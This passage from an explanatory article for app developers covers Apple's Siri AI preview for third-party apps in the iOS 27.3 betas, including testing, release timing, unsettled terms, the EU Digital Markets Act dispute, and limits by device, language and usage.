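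Parcel Desk will still need some ordinary entitlements, including one to receive push notifications about deliveries. If its actions run in an App Intents extension, the app and the extension also need the App Group entitlement to share the user's saved parcels. The developer can turn on both entitlements in Xcode. A tool that reads health data needs the same entitlement and user consent as any other code that reads it.

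### What testing requires now

The developer first needs a device running a 27.3 beta. According to MacDailyNews' *What’s new in Apple’s third betas of iOS 27.3 and iPadOS 27.3* (2026), registered developers can install it from the Software Update screen in Settings after joining the beta program. The device must also be able to run Siri AI, which depends on its model, language and region.

A developer needs the matching Xcode 27.3 beta because the macro that marks a tool is new. An earlier version of Xcode couldn't build an app that uses it.

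The developer then has to get the app onto testers' devices. Levytam reports that "internal testing" is available now. Apple uses the word "internal" in TestFlight, its service for distributing unreleased apps, which has two groups of testers:

| TestFlight group | Who can join | Apple's review |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Up to 100 members of the developer's own team | Not needed |
| External | Up to 10,000 people, whom the developer invites by email or with a public link | Needed before testing begins |

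Internal testing therefore most likely means TestFlight's internal group and builds that developers install on their own devices from Xcode. If so, Parcel Desk's developer can send the new tools to colleagues but not to 500 customers who volunteer to test the app.

This makes it harder to find out how people will phrase their requests. Colleagues who helped name the "Redirect Delivery" tool tend to say "redirect", while a customer might ask, "Can the man at number 9 take it?" The developer can partly make up for this by using the wording of old customer support emails as test requests.

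Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases Second Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More*, reports that public testers received new betas for five platforms on 19 November. Testers can use these betas to try the new Siri AI features in Apple's own apps, but not Parcel Desk's custom tools.

### When each part reaches customers

The new features have different release dates:

| Feature | When customers can expect it |
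|---|---|
| New Siri AI actions in Apple's own apps | With the 27.3 systems |
| Custom designs for an app's snippets | With the 27.3 systems |
| Third-party tools and app skills | After App Store submissions open in spring 2027 |
| Siri AI search of indexed content that fits no schema | No separate date |

Customers will probably get iOS 27.3 in December 2026. MacDailyNews reported on 1 December that Apple had indicated December without giving a day, and it expects the release in the first half of the month. Voorhees's earlier estimate, from early November, was January. Levytam (2026), in *Apple Releases iOS 27.3 Beta and iPadOS 27.3 Beta to Developers [Download]*, links this round of testing to Apple's planned December launch of Apple Intelligence in China, which also supports a December release.

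MacDailyNews also points to the third beta's build number, 24C5058a, because a final "a" often means that a release candidate is close. A release candidate is the version Apple publishes if nobody finds a serious fault. The first beta's number ended in "i" and the revised second beta's in "f".

The date for tools and skills is less precise. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) gives spring 2027 in the northern hemisphere, and Quintet (2026), in *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes*, also reports a spring window. Both reports probably rely on Apple's announcement, so their agreement doesn't make the date more certain. Apple also plans to start accepting submissions in spring, and an app with tools can reach customers only after Apple has reviewed it.

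Parcel Desk's developer will need to publish bug fixes in the meantime. Keeping the new tools and skills in a separate copy of the project would prevent them from delaying an urgent update. The custom snippet designs can go into the regular App Store version as soon as iOS 27.3 is out.

### What changed in the second and third betas

Apple released the second developer beta on 16 November with new Siri features in Safari, according to AppleInsider's *New in iOS 27.3 beta 2* (2026). One feature, "Ask About Page", lets Siri AI use a whole web page, including the parts that are off screen. MacDailyNews describes this feature only for Safari. Third-party developers should therefore keep annotating their own screens, because Siri AI otherwise relies on what is visible.

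The same beta gave Siri access to health data, with the user's permission. A running app that already saves its workouts to Apple's Health app may benefit from this before its developer writes any tools.

*What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that Apple also introduced daily limits on AI use, with different tiers for subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage service. According to MacDailyNews, the limits apply to features that run on Apple's servers, and plans with at least 200 GB of storage have higher ones. Siri AI uses those servers for every request that involves a custom tool, so these requests probably count towards the limit. If so, a customer who has used Siri AI heavily might be unable to check a parcel with it in the evening. Parcel Desk's developer should make sure that people can still check parcels in the app and its widget.

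Developers can mark an app entity, or one of its properties, as available only when the device is unlocked. In the second beta, a known issue meant that the system did not make the required check before displaying this content from third-party apps. The third beta, on 30 November, fixed this privacy fault. MacDailyNews, citing Apple's release notes, reports that the system now asks for Face ID, Touch ID or a passcode first.

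Suppose Parcel Desk stores the code for a parcel locker, and the app's developer has marked the code as protected. On the second beta, someone who picked up the owner's locked phone might have been able to get the code from Siri. Developers who tested protected content on that beta should repeat the tests on the third beta with the device locked.

Apple also added a domain of schemas for video apps. None of the thirteen domains that worked with Siri AI in iOS 27.0 covered video. A streaming service that began writing a custom "Play Episode" tool in early November may now have a template for it, and should compare its tool with the new schemas before doing more work. Apple is still extending the schemas even though it has opened Siri AI to actions that don't use them.

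With the third beta, developers can test Siri AI on a HomePod mini 2 that runs the matching HomePod beta. But Apple's list of systems for the developer preview doesn't include the HomePod, so Parcel Desk's users still need to use the app's set phrase on that device.

### Terms and costs that Apple has not settled

Apple hasn't published the final terms of use and the policies for apps that work with Siri AI, according to Radar Digital. Developers can build and test their tools now, but they don't know all the rules those tools will have to meet in spring.

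The missing terms matter most for actions that involve money. If Siri AI misunderstands a request and orders two lamps instead of one, the shop, the app's developer and the customer need to know who pays for the return. The shop's existing terms may answer that, but Apple could add its own requirements, such as a confirmation before every purchase. Apple could also set rules for skills. A food delivery app's skill might tell Siri AI to suggest the restaurants that pay the app most, and Apple has not yet said whether it would allow this.

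Apple might also charge a commission on sales made through Siri AI. Under its existing App Store rules, it usually takes a share of digital purchases, such as a subscription to extra features in Parcel Desk. It takes no share of sales of physical goods or of services that people use outside the app, such as a taxi ride or the courier's €2 charge for redirecting a parcel. The parts of the November announcement that Tsai quotes include placing an order as an example but don't mention a commission, so developers can't yet be sure the existing rules will apply unchanged.

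Users may also have to pay. Radar Digital reported on 4 November that Apple intended to charge for expanded access to its AI features but had not announced prices or allowances. The iCloud+ tiers in the second beta show part of the plan, but not whether a developer could pay for customers' requests, which would matter to a business that wants people to place orders through Siri AI.

Until Apple publishes the terms, Parcel Desk's developer can safely start with "Check Delivery", which takes no payment and changes nothing. Promising customers a paid redirection service through Siri AI, or setting its price, would be riskier.

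## What "all developers" covers

Apple opened the November preview to every kind of app, but not to every developer, country or customer. The largest exclusion is the European Union, where Apple does not offer Siri AI on the iPhone or iPad and developers cannot test it on those devices.

### Apple's wording and Tsai's quotation marks

In the announcement, Apple promises access to "any developer" and "any app". Tsai put the word "All" in quotation marks in the title of the 11 November post, *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers*, but does not explain why. The quotation marks may refer to the EU, since Tsai filed the post under "European Union" and linked to an earlier post called *No Siri AI in EU*.

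The blogger Rui Carmo, who sees no prospect of using Siri AI on iOS in the EU, called the announcement "vaguely insulting and highly disingenuous".

Greg Pierce, Anders Borum and Steve Troughton-Smith welcomed the preview in the same post, and Pierce thought it sounded "amazing". Their praise and Carmo's objection can both be fair, because they were praising what apps can now do with Siri AI and he was objecting to where it works.

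"Any developer" has at least four possible meanings, and Apple's claim holds for some of them:

| Reading | Does it hold? |
|---|---|
| Every kind of app can take part | Yes, for testing |
| Every registered developer can take part | Apparently yes outside the EU; inside it, only on the Mac and Vision Pro |
| The preview works in every place | No |
| Every customer will be able to use the result | No, because of limits on devices, languages and usage |

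### Every kind of app and every registered developer

Apple's phrase "all developers" is accurate as to the types of app covered. Siri AI no longer needs a schema to run an app's action, so the developers of Parcel Desk and Elite Hoops can both test their own tools. One exception is an app that runs only on Apple Watch, because the preview doesn't include watchOS.

According to AllThings.How, anyone who accepts Apple's free developer agreement can install the iOS 27 developer beta without buying the $99 membership. A student could therefore build a parcel app and try its tools on their own iPhone, but they would need the membership to distribute the app through TestFlight or the App Store.

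In June, developers who had installed the first beta had to join a waitlist before they could use Siri AI, according to MacRumors' *How to Get iOS 27's New Siri AI* (2026). It is unclear whether developers who start with the 27.3 beta have to do the same. A waitlist delays access but doesn't let Apple choose which kinds of developer may take part, so it is a smaller restriction than the one in the EU.

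### The European Union

Apple announced the EU exclusion on 8 June, the same day as Siri AI. The terms are in Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026):

| System | Siri AI for users in the EU | Testing by developers in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| iOS and iPadOS | No | No |
| watchOS | No, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI | No |
| macOS and visionOS | Yes | Apple has not ruled it out |

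Some early reports, including iClarified's *Apple Says DMA Will Delay Siri AI on iPhone and iPad* (2026), listed the Apple Watch among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU. Apple's statement now excludes the Watch.

The exclusion applies in the EU's 27 member states. A developer in London, Oslo or Zurich can test on an iPhone, but one in Lisbon or Berlin cannot. The parts of the November announcement that Tsai quotes don't change this.

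#### Why the Mac is different

The dispute concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that limits how companies that run the largest technology platforms can favour their own products. The law calls these companies gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires them to let other companies use the same operating system features that their own services use.

Apple is a gatekeeper for iOS, iPadOS, Safari and the App Store, but not for macOS or visionOS, according to the *EU Citizens Q&A* from the European Commission, which enforces the Digital Markets Act. This is why someone in Paris can use Siri AI on a MacBook but not on an iPhone.

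Article 6(7) would give rival assistants a claim to much of what Siri AI can do. Suppose Siri AI can find a lamp in Parcel Desk and call "Redirect Delivery". Apple would have to offer an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude an equivalent way to do both, if the user agrees.

#### Apple's reasons

Apple argues that this would be dangerous. It says the regulators' "extreme interpretation" of the law would let any AI system read and send messages, make purchases, open files and run actions in any app, without the user continuing to see and control what it does. Apple points out that security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos.

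The index that makes an app's content searchable raises privacy and security concerns. Greg Joswiak, Apple's marketing chief, told the French site Numerama that Siri AI builds a semantic index of the user's communications and data. He warned that another company with equivalent access could read all of a user's messages or delete their photos without their knowledge. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* quotes a machine translation of the interview.

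Apple proposed a **Trusted System Agent**, a layer of software between the user's data and another company's assistant. The assistant could use personal information from the device through this layer without having full access to the data. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the layer gradually over 18 months. It says the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal it made.

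#### The Commission's reply

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied the next day that the decision was "Apple's and Apple's only" because nothing in the law prevents the company from introducing new products. In his account of the 18-month plan, Apple had asked for an exemption that would have left iPhone users without an equal chance to choose any other AI agent (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He compared the Commission to a police officer who can't excuse a driver from the speed limit.

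Apple calls the plan a gradual rollout and the Commission calls it an exemption, but the two descriptions are compatible. Apple would have given rivals access in stages, and Siri AI would have had abilities that rivals lacked until the last stage was complete.

They disagree more seriously about how much Apple had prepared. The Financial Times reported in July that Apple had first proposed the technical solution in November 2025 but had not built it. Gruber (2026), who writes the Apple blog Daring Fireball, quotes the report and adds that Apple sent a team that included engineers to Brussels. By Gruber's account, the team asked whether the finished agent would comply with the law, and the Commission replied that Apple should build it first. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on a system for the EU without knowing whether it would comply.

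Gruber finds Apple more credible because it said on the record that its proposal was detailed, while the Financial Times quoted an anonymous official who said it was not. But the Commission has made the same criticism publicly, writing in its Q&A that Apple did not develop a concrete proposal that would comply with the law. Both sides are therefore on the record, and neither has published the proposal, which could settle the disagreement.

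Apple has good reason to want an answer in advance, because the Commission can fine a gatekeeper up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20% for repeated infringements. But rivals could permanently lose customers while they wait for access, which gives the Commission a reason to refuse a delay.

Pixel Envy points out that Apple offers Siri AI in the EU on the Mac, where other companies' software already has more freedom than on an iPhone. This weakens Apple's security argument. The law also lets gatekeepers take protective measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate. Apple could therefore add some safeguards for rival assistants, but it can't be sure beforehand that the Commission will accept them.

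#### Talks since June

Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, and the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, discussed the dispute in a video call on 30 June. A Commission spokesperson confirmed the call and described it as constructive, according to Reuters' *EU says it held 'constructive' talks with Apple CEO Cook* (2026). *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the launch remained blocked afterwards.

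In August, Apple and the Commission were still giving different explanations. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) contrasted Apple's account with the Commission's Q&A, in which the Commission promises to keep discussing a safe solution that complies with the law. The two sides appear not to have reached an agreement by early December, and Apple has given no date for Siri AI on the iPhone or iPad in the EU.

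The Commission's plans for Google show what it may expect from Apple. In April 2026 it proposed measures that would let rival AI services work with apps on Android phones, for example to send an email with the user's preferred app, order food or share a photo. Gruber doubts that Apple would ever accept similar terms, especially a requirement to let other companies' assistants run in the background without restriction.

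The November preview may make agreement harder. Now that developers can give Siri AI actions outside Apple's schemas, Apple would have to offer rival assistants equivalent access to many more actions. This is an inference, because neither side has publicly linked the preview to the talks.

### How a developer in the EU can test

In *Supported end-to-end testing route for EU-based developers targeting Siri AI*, a post on Apple's developer forum, Noel133708 asked how a developer in the EU with mostly US customers should test an app. Noel133708 wanted to check on a real iPhone whether Siri AI finds the right action, fills in its parameters and handles errors and confirmations, and suggested that Apple could offer remote devices or a controlled testing mode.

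An Apple engineer replied with a link to a form for requesting interoperability with iOS and iPadOS in the EU. The engineer didn't mention any way to test now or say whether Apple plans to provide one. Developers can't use the form to check whether "Has my package come yet?" leads to "Check Delivery".

Parcel Desk's developer would have three partial alternatives in Berlin:

- **Apple's testing framework.** This tests the app's own code, but not whether Siri AI would choose the action.
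- **A Mac or Vision Pro.** The preview includes both systems, and Apple's ban on testing in the EU doesn't mention them. The developer could try custom tools and skills there, provided that Parcel Desk has a version for the device.
- **A colleague outside the EU.** Someone on the team in London could install the app on an iPhone and send back the results. Apple hasn't confirmed that it supports this arrangement.

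The Mac is probably the most useful of these, because the developer can repeat a test immediately after changing a tool's description. But it doesn't reproduce everything that happens on an iPhone. For example, Siri AI might interpret "this one" differently when the Mac version shows ten parcels and the iPhone version shows three.

Siri AI may be less dependable on the Vision Pro. In the forum thread *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, a developer reported that it didn't appear for many French owners with French Apple accounts, even when the system language was English. The report concerns an early beta, so Apple may since have fixed the problem. A developer should still confirm that Siri AI works on their own headset before relying on it for testing.

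Apple hasn't made clear whether developers in the EU can give custom tools to customers elsewhere. Its June statement says they cannot "test or use" the new features for their apps on iOS. If "use" includes releasing an app with tools, Parcel Desk's developer couldn't offer them even to customers in New York. If it means only using Siri AI in the EU, the developer could release the tools but would have no direct way to test them on an iPhone first. Noel133708 assumed that releasing them outside the EU was possible, and the engineer neither confirmed nor corrected this.

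### China

Apple also left China out of the initial launch, according to iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026). That may change in December 2026, when Apple reportedly plans to launch Apple Intelligence there.

Apple Intelligence includes writing and photo tools as well as Siri AI, so its arrival in China wouldn't mean that Parcel Desk's tools work there. A developer with Chinese customers should wait until Apple lists Siri AI itself as available in China, then test a custom tool there.

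### Which customers can use the tools

Even outside the EU and China, many iPhone owners won't be able to use an app's tools when the App Store starts accepting them in spring.

#### Devices

Siri AI requires an iPhone 15 Pro or newer, so someone with an iPhone 14 can install Parcel Desk but can't ask Siri AI about a parcel. An Apple Watch wouldn't help, because Siri AI works on the watch only when it's paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI.

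Apple's most powerful on-device model has a higher hardware requirement. A reader's comment under MacRumors' waitlist article quotes a report that this model needs an iPhone 17 Pro or iPhone Air. Someone with an iPhone 15 Pro should still be able to use Parcel Desk's tools, since Siri AI processes those requests on Apple's servers.

#### Languages

The device's language matters too. Siri AI launched in English, with five more languages scheduled for October. MacRumors (2026) reported on 26 October that Apple had released iOS 27.2 with new Siri AI languages.

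Apple Intelligence supports more languages than Siri AI. Apple (2026) lists German, Italian and Turkish, for example, none of which was in the October schedule for Siri AI. A developer who checks only the Apple Intelligence list could promise Siri AI to customers who can't use it in their own language.

The new languages also don't remove the EU restriction. French helps Parcel Desk's customers in Montreal and Geneva, and Portuguese is useful in São Paulo, but Siri AI is still unavailable on iPhones in Paris and Lisbon.

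#### Age

Apple does not mention a minimum age in its EU statement or on its support page about usage limits, but the separate terms and conditions for Siri AI may set one. The developer of a homework app for ten-year-olds should check those terms, and test with a child's account, before depending on Siri AI.

The following examples show how these limits combine for Parcel Desk after it releases its tools:

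| Customer | Can they ask Siri AI about a parcel? |
|---|---|
| In Toronto, with an iPhone 16 set to English | Yes |
| In Toronto, with an iPhone 14 and a new Apple Watch | No |
| In Zurich, with an iPhone 17 set to German | Not with the languages Apple scheduled for October |
| In Lyon, with an iPhone 17 and a MacBook | Only on the MacBook, if Parcel Desk has a Mac version |

Parcel Desk should keep its App Shortcuts for people without Siri AI. A customer in Lyon, for example, should still be able to say the set phrase "Check my delivery in Parcel Desk" to the older Siri on an iPhone.

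### Daily limits and paid access

On a support page about usage limits, Apple lists Siri AI among the features that rely on its larger server models. It says it will limit use of these features "in the future" and charge a fee for more access. Anyone who reaches a feature's limit will have to wait before using it again.

Apple hasn't yet updated this wording to match the daily limits in the second beta of iOS 27.3, and the page doesn't give the number of requests allowed per day.

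Apple says the limit can vary with the complexity of a request and with demand on the system, so it may not be a simple count of requests. "Where is my delivery?" needs one tool call, while arranging ten deliveries around a holiday might need thirteen. The holiday request could use much more of a customer's allowance, but developers can't calculate the difference until Apple explains how it measures complexity.

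Reports about the price of extra access have also changed. In July, MacRumors (2026) inferred from comments by the journalist Mark Gurman that subscribers with 2 TB of iCloud+ storage would get higher limits. MacDailyNews later reported that a smaller 200 GB plan would be enough. That report is better evidence because it describes the system in the beta.

Apple's list also includes apps that use its models directly through Private Cloud Compute. If Parcel Desk had its own AI feature that summarised customs papers, that feature could also have a limit. Apple describes the limits as specific to each feature, so reaching the limit for customs summaries wouldn't necessarily stop the customer from checking a parcel through Siri AI.
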